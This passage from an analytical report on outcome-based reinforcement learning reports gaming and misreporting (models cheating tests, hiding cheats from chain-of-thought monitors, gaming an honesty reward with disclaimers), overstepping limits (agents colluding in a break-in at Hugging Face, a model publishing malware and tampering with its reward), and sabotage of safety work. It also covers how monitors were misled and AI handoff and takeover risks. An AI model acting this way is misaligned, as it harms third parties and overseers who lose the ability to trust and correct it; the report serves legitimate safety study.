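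AI assistants could raise ρ. An assistant might point out that a set of tests doesn't cover night shifts, or spend a week tracing the effects of a design that an engineer has ten minutes to review. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, expect overseers to need such help when tasks are near or beyond the limit of what experts can handle. Teams of copies of a model, as in amplification, could provide it.

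If the assistant can make the overseer understand a strategy, the strategy is teachable, and approving it is fairly safe provided the explanation is honest. Training on such approvals could take a model a long way beyond what people would invent, but not to strategies they can't follow. If the assistant can only report that a baffling plan will work, the overseer has to take its word. Training on that approval would teach inhuman strategies, so it would again be the dangerous kind of RL.

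Farquhar and colleagues describe how trust in the assistant can go wrong. The overseer of the loan model might ask a prediction market how useful each summary will be. Traders could spot the hidden clues about nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning them. The overseer would then approve the behaviour that MONA is supposed to prevent.

An assistant might also share the trained model's blind spots, especially if both come from the same base model. Yang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stops improving or declines. We think AI assistance will raise the limit a good deal, particularly where a person can check each criticism. We don't see how it could raise the limit above human understanding unless people trust a judge whose reasons they can't assess.

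### Grading the chain of thought

Rewarding good reasoning can also make bad reasoning harder to find. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. Penalising those thoughts reduced the cheating somewhat, but with enough training the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

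The loan experiment had a similar result. An automatic monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summaries, and the average penalty soon fell below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nationality still determined many decisions. However, the penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject before RL.

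OpenAI says it tries to avoid grading chains of thought during RL, but in 2026 it discovered that it had sometimes done so by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reported that its evidence made it less concerned about these incidents, but that it still expected that enough pressure on the chain of thought would make monitoring less reliable. It kept its policy and said it was working to prevent further accidents. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, to which Greenblatt contributed, explains that the graders were language models whose scores help set the reward. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

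This policy conflicts with the simplest form of process-based reward, in which the overseer grades every line of reasoning. A developer can avoid the conflict by having the model present a plan, then grading the plan and the model's actions but not its private reasoning. The overseer can then monitor the private reasoning for signs of cheating. But the developer gives up some control, because the model could reach an approved plan for reasons that nobody has approved. Training also still affects the private reasoning, because RL on results strengthens whatever reasoning came before a success.

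### The usefulness cost

Suppose a model trained on results completes 90% of payroll jobs, while the same model trained only on approved steps completes 70%. The 20-percentage-point gap is the usefulness lost by training only on approved steps. A developer who still wants 90% could start from a smarter base model, but Greenblatt warned that this brings other risks. For example, a smarter model may be better at noticing when it is in training and at finding what its overseer will miss.

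So a safer reward can leave the world less safe if it needs a much smarter model to do the same work. That depends on how much performance the safer reward loses, which the experiments suggest varies with the task. In the school mathematics problems, step ratings hardly reduced accuracy. In Camera Dropbox, MONA was far more useful than ordinary RL, because the ordinary agent used its ability to cheat. The loss should be large where good strategies look bad to overseers. For move 37, the whole ability might be lost, and a smarter model would not help if the overseer kept rejecting the move.

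A developer might try to save money by using ordinary RL first and switching to a safer reward once the model is competent. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues began MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and it learned to do the task properly in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. That is encouraging, but the environment was a grid of only 16 squares. A language model might stop using a dangerous strategy during training and still be able to return to it later. The developer would also still face the dangers of ordinary RL during the first stage.

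Greenblatt predicted that developers would do too little of the safer RL, partly because it might need a huge amount of skilled human labour. He thought that if they did plenty of high-quality process-based RL, it could make AI more useful before it became much smarter.

Rating individual steps by hand takes a lot of labour. If each of the 800,000 ratings collected by Lightman and colleagues took one minute, they took about 13,300 hours in total, or nearly seven years of full-time work, and they covered only school-competition mathematics. Suppose a month-long project has 1,000 steps and an expert needs ten minutes to judge each one. Reviewing a single attempt would take 167 hours, and reviewing 1,000 attempts would take about 83 years of full-time work. Lightman and colleagues estimated that rating only the most convincing solutions, most of which were wrong, made the ratings about 2.6 times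 as efficient. The same gain would reduce the 83 years to about 32.

Most published research uses automatic checks of results, which fits Greenblatt's prediction, but companies don't reveal how much they spend on expert judgement of steps. Conditions have also changed since he made the prediction. Language models used as graders can review 1,000 attempts in days, so labour need no longer be the main obstacle. Developers who rely on these graders still need skilled people to find what the graders miss, and that work gets harder as the model being trained improves.

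## What has outcome-based training taught recent models?

When Leong asked his question in May 2024, developers had not yet released reasoning models trained with large amounts of outcome-based RL. Two years later, there are many documented cases of bad behaviour, but it is harder to show that RL caused them. A released model has gone through many kinds of training, and nobody outside the company can repeat the process with one kind left out. Controlled experiments come closer to doing that, but most use weaker models.

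### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks will also misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment."

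MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught a model some ways to cheat, either through hints in its instructions or by training it on invented documents about them. They then used RL to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks with tests the model could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to reason about harmful goals and to cooperate with malicious people in unrelated situations. When asked to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage.

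Ordinary safety training with human ratings made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to change the instructions during RL so that they described cheating as acceptable. The model cheated as much as before, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

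A toy calculation shows why it might work. Suppose a model has learned from text that 1% of programmers are dishonest, and that a dishonest programmer fakes the payroll test results 90% of the time, while an honest one does so 1% of the time. If RL makes the model fake the results, the probability that it is behaving as a dishonest programmer would is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%.

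If the instructions ask for tricks, an honest programmer will also supply them 90% of the time, so the probability stays at 1%. Nobody has shown that networks do anything like this calculation, but it fits the results.

Outsiders could not check the experiment directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of between 7 and 120 billion parameters. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, and 10.8 of those percentage points came from a single test. In that test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for breaking the law to get its own trading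 program expanded. It framed the colleague 65% of the time. The largest model hardly changed when it learned to cheat from hints, and in another version of the experiment it ended up misbehaving less.

A second replication gave clearer results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used RL to train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. As the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more on other evaluations. In RL runs where it never learned to cheat, misbehaviour did not rise, so the cheating seems to matter more than RL itself.

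Inoculation prompting also worked for Jose and Stastny. It had made no measurable difference in the UK experiments, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that it was hard to conclude much from this result because the rates of misbehaviour were low and the error bars were wide.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating helps developers find and fix loopholes. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view in debate. But after RL it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would score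 highest is 1/126, or 0.8%. Asking this model what it thought of cheating before RL would have given a developer a very misleading idea of how learning to cheat would affect it.

### Eighty flawed tasks from real training

These experiments used hints or invented documents to get the cheating started. Anthropic has since run one that is closer to what happens by accident, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its researchers collected 80 RL environments, each a task with the software and scoring that go with it. Models had cheated on some of these during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the rest allowed cheating. The researchers then trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on all 80.

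The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several models that Anthropic has released.

Anthropic later tested a model trained this way in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July. The model attacked in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%), while none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked in any run.

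We think this is the best evidence that outcome-based RL can cause serious misbehaviour in a model near the frontier, because it compares versions of a model with and without the flawed training. However, another language model simulated the results of the model's actions, so those actions had no real consequences. The researchers also chose these 80 environments for their flaws, whereas a normal training run contains many sound ones. Anthropic concluded that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to misalignment but are not its only cause.

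### A test score that depends on the cheating

Models also cheat when nobody has tried to make them cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it obtained hidden code that showed the expected answer.

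| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top estimate is at least 24 times the bottom one, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. So when a model exploits its tests, its capabilities become harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone who wants to stop short of a dangerous level.

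The test does not show how Sol learned to cheat. RL on flawed tasks is the most obvious explanation, but METR noted that the wording of the tasks and the software around the model also affect how often it cheats.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had started exchanging messages, and that about 700 of these later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of Sol.

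The incident began with tasks that had no permitted solution, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. Instead of reporting the problem, agents given such tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The break-in seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

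The agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help each other.

Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as reward-seeking. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Many had already seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify them, so they may have thought volunteering wouldn't hurt their chances. But one OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, their helpfulness may also have come from training, in a form nobody intended.

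Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that. They report that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. That makes a link with RL more likely, although a behaviour can occur in training even if the reward did not strengthen it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour like this can be traced to particular RL runs.

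The attack also shows how hard it is to oversee a large number of agents. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. In six days they used roughly $400,000 of computing credit to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents were copies of Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. As far as anyone can tell, people could have understood each step of the attack, but there were far too many steps for three people to read. Cotra described this problem in 2022 with her sped-up film.

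### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic then checked its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Throughout, it wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

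Anthropic at first believed such statements, and later regretted it. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. They called this biased reasoning, and also found the model reckless.

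Biased reasoning should have become more common during training if RL had rewarded it. The researchers found mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training attempts early in RL, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. In Claude Opus 5, a newer model, the rate stayed between 2.5% and 2.7%. They found no single root cause, but thought these figures suggested that their RL environments did not directly encourage the behaviour.

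This is evidence against blaming RL for everything, but RL may still have contributed. The rates measure how often biased reasoning occurs, not how serious it is, and the first measurement was taken after some RL. The researchers also found that in about 0.025% of its training attempts, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that a website or application was fake. These attempts were concentrated in a group of flawed tasks, and in some cases the flaws made the intended solution unavailable. During training, the model was right that the website was fake, but Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one.

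RL also provided part of the remedy. Anthropic has built environments in which a task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns reward only if it accepts this and stops. Researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its RL training and continued training it with more of these environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score for biased reasoning |
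|---|---|
| Midway through RL | 5.2 |
| Finished model | 4.1 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. It released the one without, because employees found it much more usable and there were signs that the environments made the model lazy. The company now thinks that decision was a mistake and that the environments probably didn't cause the laziness. The released version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which may be part of why employees preferred it. So Anthropic gave up some safety to avoid a loss of usefulness that may have been negligible.

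### Can people still read the reasoning?

Many of these findings depend on people being able to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Brandes worried that RL on results would make this reasoning unreliable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face still had readable reasoning after such training. They wrote quite openly about cheating, and the investigators relied heavily on what they wrote.

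Outcome-based training does not reliably make reasoning more informative either. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measured, at different stages of RL on checked results, how well a model's written reasoning reflects what it is actually doing. The match sometimes improved early in training, but that depended on the training data, and a model could get better at solving problems without becoming more transparent. The improvements came mainly from the model's answers becoming less varied and from the model attending more to the question, rather than from it relying more on its written reasoning.

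In some of the UK experiments, a model attempted the problem honestly in its reasoning, then submitted a cheat that the reasoning never mentioned. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often when they applied a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. One possible reason is that paragraphs about cheating would depart much further from the original model's writing than a one-line cheat does. If so, a penalty meant to keep RL under control can encourage the model to leave its cheating out of its reasoning.

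Mythos 5's chain of thought was fully readable, but it misled an automatic monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript of the worst incident. With the chain of thought included, the monitor flagged around 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When it saw only the actions, it flagged about 50%. This result contradicts the assumption in most monitoring research that seeing more of a model's reasoning helps.

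Training can also affect the reasoning directly. Like OpenAI, Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs.

### What the developers paused

Anthropic had been worried about flawed environments before the July incidents. In February 2026, it undid three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", including on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

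By the spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems, including broken tasks and loopholes. After the July incidents it paused RL in higher-risk environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that the pause was meant to give it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, though some higher-risk environments were still waiting for review.

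OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. At the time of publication, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold while the company tried smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models would behave well. OpenAI also began requiring closer monitoring of all RL with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

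Both companies kept using outcome-based RL, but they put stronger barriers and monitoring around it, repaired or removed flawed tasks, and trained more on good behaviour. These changes make sense if the problem is exploitable rewards. They would do much less about strategies that nobody can understand, because a monitor has to recognise something as bad to flag it.

### Exploits came first

In almost every case in this record, models exploited their rewards rather than finding inhuman strategies, and people understood the exploits once they looked at them. Some of what the agents did in July may be inhuman in the weak sense that nobody would have thought of it, but the investigators could still explain it in ordinary English. None of this is good evidence for the necessity claim.

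The record doesn't rule out that models already use strategies people can't understand, since investigators looked for behaviour they could recognise as harmful and would tend to miss a strategy whose harm they couldn't see. But we know of no incident that can only be explained this way, and flawed rewards explain many of the incidents fairly well.

These harms also came from models that are far from wildly superhuman. METR estimated that Sol was not much better than other leading models at software and research tasks, and did not think it could fully automate AI research. So a world that gave up wildly superhuman AI would still have to deal with models like these. Barnett and Gillen expected dangers to appear well before superintelligence, and these harms support them so far, although nothing has come close to the catastrophe they had in mind.

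Developers can close a loophole without removing any useful ability, and Anthropic's newer models are some evidence that developers can reduce the danger. In simulations based on its incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

Closing the loopholes is difficult. If 10% of 10,000 environments are flawed and reviewers catch 90% of those, 100 flawed environments remain, which is more than Anthropic used to produce its badly behaved model. They would be a much smaller share of the training, though, so the effect should be weaker. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors, and it says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

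### How misaligned are current models?

People disagree about what this evidence shows. Anthropic considers its four incidents serious but does not think they reveal a new kind of misalignment. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are on.

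Some safety researchers also say that a few years ago they expected models this capable to behave worse than they do. For example, models generally admit to a mistake when asked directly, and habits learned in one setting have spread less widely than some people feared. The inconsistent results in the UK replication fit this view. But much of that discussion was about models up to Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't account for the Hugging Face attack. Cotra investigated the attack and, speaking for herself on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

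We give only moderate weight to the developers' own reassurances. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September had decided they were partly misalignment. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its testing before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

METR took some comfort from how obvious Sol's misbehaviour was. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to hide it, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic effort to gain power. However, METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testing the finished model can't show whether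 it has stopped cheating or learned to hide it, and METR thinks finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

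## How much of what people want could be had without such models?

Greenblatt claimed in 2024 that people can get almost everything they want without wildly superhuman AI, but he gave no argument for it. The closest he has since come to giving one is the Redwood Research post on deferring to AIs, which is about one unusually hard job, managing the arrival of powerful AI. The job includes developing more capable successors that still do what people intend, dealing with threats such as a reckless competitor, and deciding what to do next. Greenblatt guesses that AIs about as good as top human experts could do it. If so, they could presumably do most other intellectual work too.

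### Handing over at the lowest workable level

Greenblatt would give the job to AIs only slightly more capable than it requires. The more capable an AI is, the more he worries that it is scheming, or pretending to cooperate while secretly pursuing its own aims. A less capable AI is also easier to oversee and contain, and does less damage if stolen.

Greenblatt considers the objection that such an AI might be too slow. Suppose people need four months to work out how to hand over safely, and the work handed over would take human experts two years. An AI that works 20 times as fast as people would finish it in about five weeks, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish in a day and a half. With the preparation included, the faster AI shortens the total only from about five months to four. It would save much more on a job that would take experts 20 years, finishing in two weeks instead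 of a year. But the slower AI could use some of that year to decide whether to build a faster successor, and Greenblatt would rather leave that decision to it. His proposal therefore allows for wildly superhuman AI, but implies that people don't need to build it themselves.

An alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen calls this threshold the "minimum handoff" level. The roadmap accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts and plans for AI. An AI reaches this level when its general abilities would be enough for the job if it were also trustworthy and had some extra training in particular skills. It must at least be able to automate AI research and technical safety research. An AI can reach this level without being safe. By default, the roadmap advises the leading company to stop making its AI more capable at this point, spend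 most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy, and then hand over.

Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft, to be read as internal research notes. They assume a company only one to twelve months ahead of its rivals, and say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of following the plan in that situation. In the Redwood post, Greenblatt says that handing over in a rush would be hugely risky and that he would much prefer more time. He mostly assumes that developers will have dealt with scheming separately, so his argument is about how capable an AI needs to be and leaves open whether anyone will be able to trust it.

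The minimum is also uncertain, because it depends on whichever necessary skill AIs are worst at. Safety research involves messy conceptual questions whose answers can take years to check. RL on checked results gives a model little practice with these questions. By the time an AI is as good at them as a top expert, it may already be far better than any human at programming, and people would have had to accept that along the way.

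### Three million expert-years a year

In the Redwood post, Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies working at once. If 100,000 copies each work at 30 times human speed, they do

100,000 × 30 = 3 million

expert-years of work in a year. That is as much as 75,000 people do in careers of 40 years.

The copies won't achieve as much as this suggests, because they will sometimes duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. If the rate of progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, 100 times as many researchers get results only 10 times as fast.

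Some parts of a project can't go faster at all. If a share f of the work stays at its old speed and AIs do the rest s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with many processors. If AIs do nine tenths of the project 30 times as fast but can't speed up the other tenth, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.03), or about 7.7.

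| Share that AIs can't speed up | Overall factor if the rest goes 30 times as fast | Overall factor if the rest goes 500 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 83 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

When half of a project can only move at human speed, a much faster AI makes hardly any difference. This supports the sufficiency claim for many of the things people want. But the formula treats f as fixed, and a cleverer researcher might lower it by finding a way to do without the slow part. How often that would happen depends on the kind of project.

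A medicine might normally need five years of research followed by seven years of trials and approval. If AIs did the research 30 times as fast, it would take two months, and patients would get the medicine after a little over seven years instead of twelve. Infinitely fast research would save only another two months. But companies can test many medicines at once, so people could have far more treatments even if each still took years to arrive.

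A qualitatively superhuman AI could help more if it predicted side effects so well that clinical trials became unnecessary. However, regulators would have to trust predictions whose reasoning they couldn't follow, and the obvious way to build that trust is to compare the predictions with trial results. Such an AI may also be the only kind that could find cures for some diseases, and perhaps for ageing. We don't know of any way to tell in advance which diseases would require it.

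Software has fewer built-in delays. Suppose that redesigning the payroll system takes 1,000 hours, including ten for the company to decide its overtime rules. If AIs do everything else 30 times as fast, the project takes 43 hours. If the company also wants its own engineers to read the code, which takes 200 of the original 1,000 hours, the project takes about 236 hours. Most of that time is human review, which a smarter AI wouldn't shorten unless it wrote code that was easier to read. A design that nobody could follow would save time only if the company gave up on reading the code.

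Alignment research is the hardest case to judge. If testing an idea takes a two-week training run, it still takes two weeks however fast the AIs doing the research think, and those AIs use chips that could otherwise run experiments. People also need time to understand the results, which Greenblatt expects to be the main bottleneck before the handover to AIs. The handover is attractive partly because it removes this bottleneck, but it does so by removing the people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

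### Services and tools

The engineer Eric Drexler defended a different version of the sufficiency claim in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that what people want from AI is services, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and that each service can come from a system built for that task. When somebody needs a new service, developers build it with the help of services that automate AI research. Together, the systems can do anything a general AI could, although no single one is general.

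For the payroll program, one service could turn the overtime rules into precise statements, another could write the code, and another could look for a proof that the code obeys the rules. None of them would need information about the company's plans or a goal that depended on what happened next month.

Drexler's services could still be superhuman at their own tasks, so he and Greenblatt would give up different things. In the Redwood post, Greenblatt suggests that one such specialist, an AI with extremely superhuman ability at proofs, might speed up safety research while adding less risk than greater general ability would, although a lack of some other skill would soon limit the work.

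Joining the services together is difficult. If people do it, they are the bottleneck again. If another AI does it, that AI needs to understand the whole project, so it looks a lot like the general system Drexler wanted to avoid. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks that building a large system out of AIs that each aim only to complete their own immediate task might prevent some kinds of misbehaviour, but could make the system inefficient, with faults like those of a bureaucracy whose employees consider only their own jobs.

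The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a more cautious proposal in 2025. He was most worried about systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy, and argued that people should build trustworthy tools instead. A tool could have one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, for instance, is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre's limit is much lower than Greenblatt's, because an AI that can take over safety research from people would far exceed it. He thought even AI competitive with human experts could disrupt society faster than people could manage, and might begin to improve itself.

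People may lose less than one would expect by giving up expert-level AI. Suppose Aguirre's tools make drug researchers five times as fast, while the faster AIs would make them 30 times as fast. With the tools, the five years of research take one year, and patients get the medicine after eight years, about ten months later than with the faster AIs. For software, the delay would be proportionally much larger. A company would get a working payroll system either way, but if 1% of the redesign stayed at human speed and nobody reviewed the code, it would take 208 hours with the tools and 43 hours with the faster AIs.

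### Would work that people can check be enough?

Even if people could get almost everything they want without such models, security might be the exception. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people need something from AI that they won't be able to check.

Yudkowsky argues that soon after one group is able to build an AI that could destroy the world, others will be able to as well. It therefore isn't enough for the first group to be careful. Somebody has to stop all the others, an action he calls a "pivotal act". His best-known example is using an AI to melt all the GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. People can't do such a thing today, or they wouldn't need an AI for it. The AI's plan would have to rely on something people don't know, so they couldn't work out everything the plan would lead to. Yudkowsky concludes that no output people can check is powerful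 enough to save the world.

People can sometimes check an idea they couldn't have thought of. Grandmasters missed AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre but could understand it once they had seen it, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician would have found. But a plan for stopping every other AI project in the world has to work on governments, companies and armies, whose responses can't be worked out from a set of rules. We think Yudkowsky is largely right that people couldn't check a plan like that. An AI trying to deceive its overseers would also choose a plan whose flaws they were likely to miss, which would make its work much harder to check than an honest colleague's.

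Christiano replied later the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He first listed many points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In a later comment, he put the risk of losing control in this way at around 20%, while Yudkowsky's essay conveys near certainty.

Christiano's main disagreement was about what AIs will be able to do before they become catastrophically dangerous. He expected them to suggest ideas for alignment research, find problems with those ideas and propose improvements, all in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. He also rejected the search for a single pivotal act, and thought AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment methods, convincing demonstrations of the risk, and stronger defences that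 leave less for a hostile AI to exploit. He thought people could check much of this work, because in almost every field it is far easier to evaluate a result than to produce it.

One reader of the exchange thought much of the wider disagreement depended on whether AIs become very useful before they become very dangerous. If they don't, several of Yudkowsky's other points become much more plausible. Events since then support Christiano on usefulness. AI agents did most of the reading for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But they were copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, so AI can become useful and somewhat dangerous at the same time. Nothing so far has been catastrophic, so Christiano's order of events has held up, though it hasn't yet been severely tested.

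The gain from checking is also limited. Suppose it takes a tenth as long to check a piece of research as to produce it. A thousand human reviewers could then check 10,000 expert-years of work each year, or about 0.3% of the 3 million the AIs produced. That is still ten times as much as the reviewers could produce themselves, which might be enough if they had decades, but not if a rival was three months behind.

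This is roughly why Greenblatt proposes to hand over without checking everything. He accepts that nobody will be able to check much of the work that matters most, which is a large part of Yudkowsky's objection. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks people could come to trust the AIs themselves by testing how they behave on other difficult tasks. The tests would have to show that good behaviour carries over to work nobody can grade, at a scale nobody has tried. Greenblatt expects this to be hard, and a huge mess if developers have to do it within a few months.

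Yudkowsky's essay also gives some support to the sufficiency claim. He wrote that he didn't consider any of the difficulties impossible for "merely human science and engineering", given 100 years and unlimited retries. If so, solving alignment doesn't require thoughts that people can't think. A thousand researchers working for 100 years would do 100,000 expert-years of work, which 100,000 copies running at 30 times human speed could do in 12 days. If coordination problems made that ten times slower, it would take four months.

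Retries are much harder to get. The copies can repeat an experiment on a small model as often as they like, but nobody can repeat the first handover to an AI that could take over the world. Faster research helps to the extent that small experiments predict what will happen at that handover. Yudkowsky thinks they won't predict it well enough, and a qualitatively smarter AI might help with this problem. The problem would then be an exception to the sufficiency claim, but an awkward one, because people would need to trust such an AI before they had found out how to.

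*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests replacing the pivotal act with an "AI defense system", since it is uncertain what form the protection would take. Alignment research would then have to produce a trustworthy AI capable enough to work in such a system. We find this framing more useful because it shows that the capability people need depends on what they must defend against. Expert-level AIs could repair a lot of insecure software and might well protect the world against other expert-level AIs, but they would have little chance against a wildly superhuman attacker.

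### Human-level learning with far more data

Greenblatt worries that the job might require an AI that learns as efficiently as a top expert, because the work involves unprecedented situations with hardly any data to learn from. Such an AI could keep learning beyond one human lifetime.

Running expert-level AI at the scale that makes it look sufficient could also make it superhuman. If 100,000 copies do 3 million expert-years of work in a year and can pool what they learn, a single model ends the year with the experience of 75,000 careers. A human doctor with that much experience would probably notice patterns that no other doctor could see, and might struggle to explain them. The AI would then have surpassed top experts without anyone having decided to make it superhuman.

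Some of this learning could also be RL of the dangerous kind. An AI that tries things on the job, sees what succeeds and changes accordingly is learning from outcomes, even if its developer doesn't call the process RL. So a developer might avoid dangerous RL throughout training and still have it happen after release.

Greenblatt's tentative guess is that the job doesn't require such efficient learning, because AIs can make up for slower learning with more data and their other advantages. He isn't confident, and says that this makes his proposal look substantially less attractive. Learning like a top expert might also need so much computing power that an AI could do it only occasionally, which would let it handle a few unfamiliar problems without becoming superhuman at everything. If neither holds, he offers no particular solution beyond saying that developers would need to be more careful.

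A developer could try to keep the copies from pooling their experience, or have them store what they learn in readable notes instead of changes to the network, which would help people see what had changed. But both restrictions would make the AIs less useful, and a company under pressure would be tempted to drop them. The learning problem therefore seems to us a more serious challenge to the sufficiency claim than Yudkowsky's point about checking. AIs may not stay near human level unless people deliberately limit how much they learn.

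### Wanting more than one's rivals have

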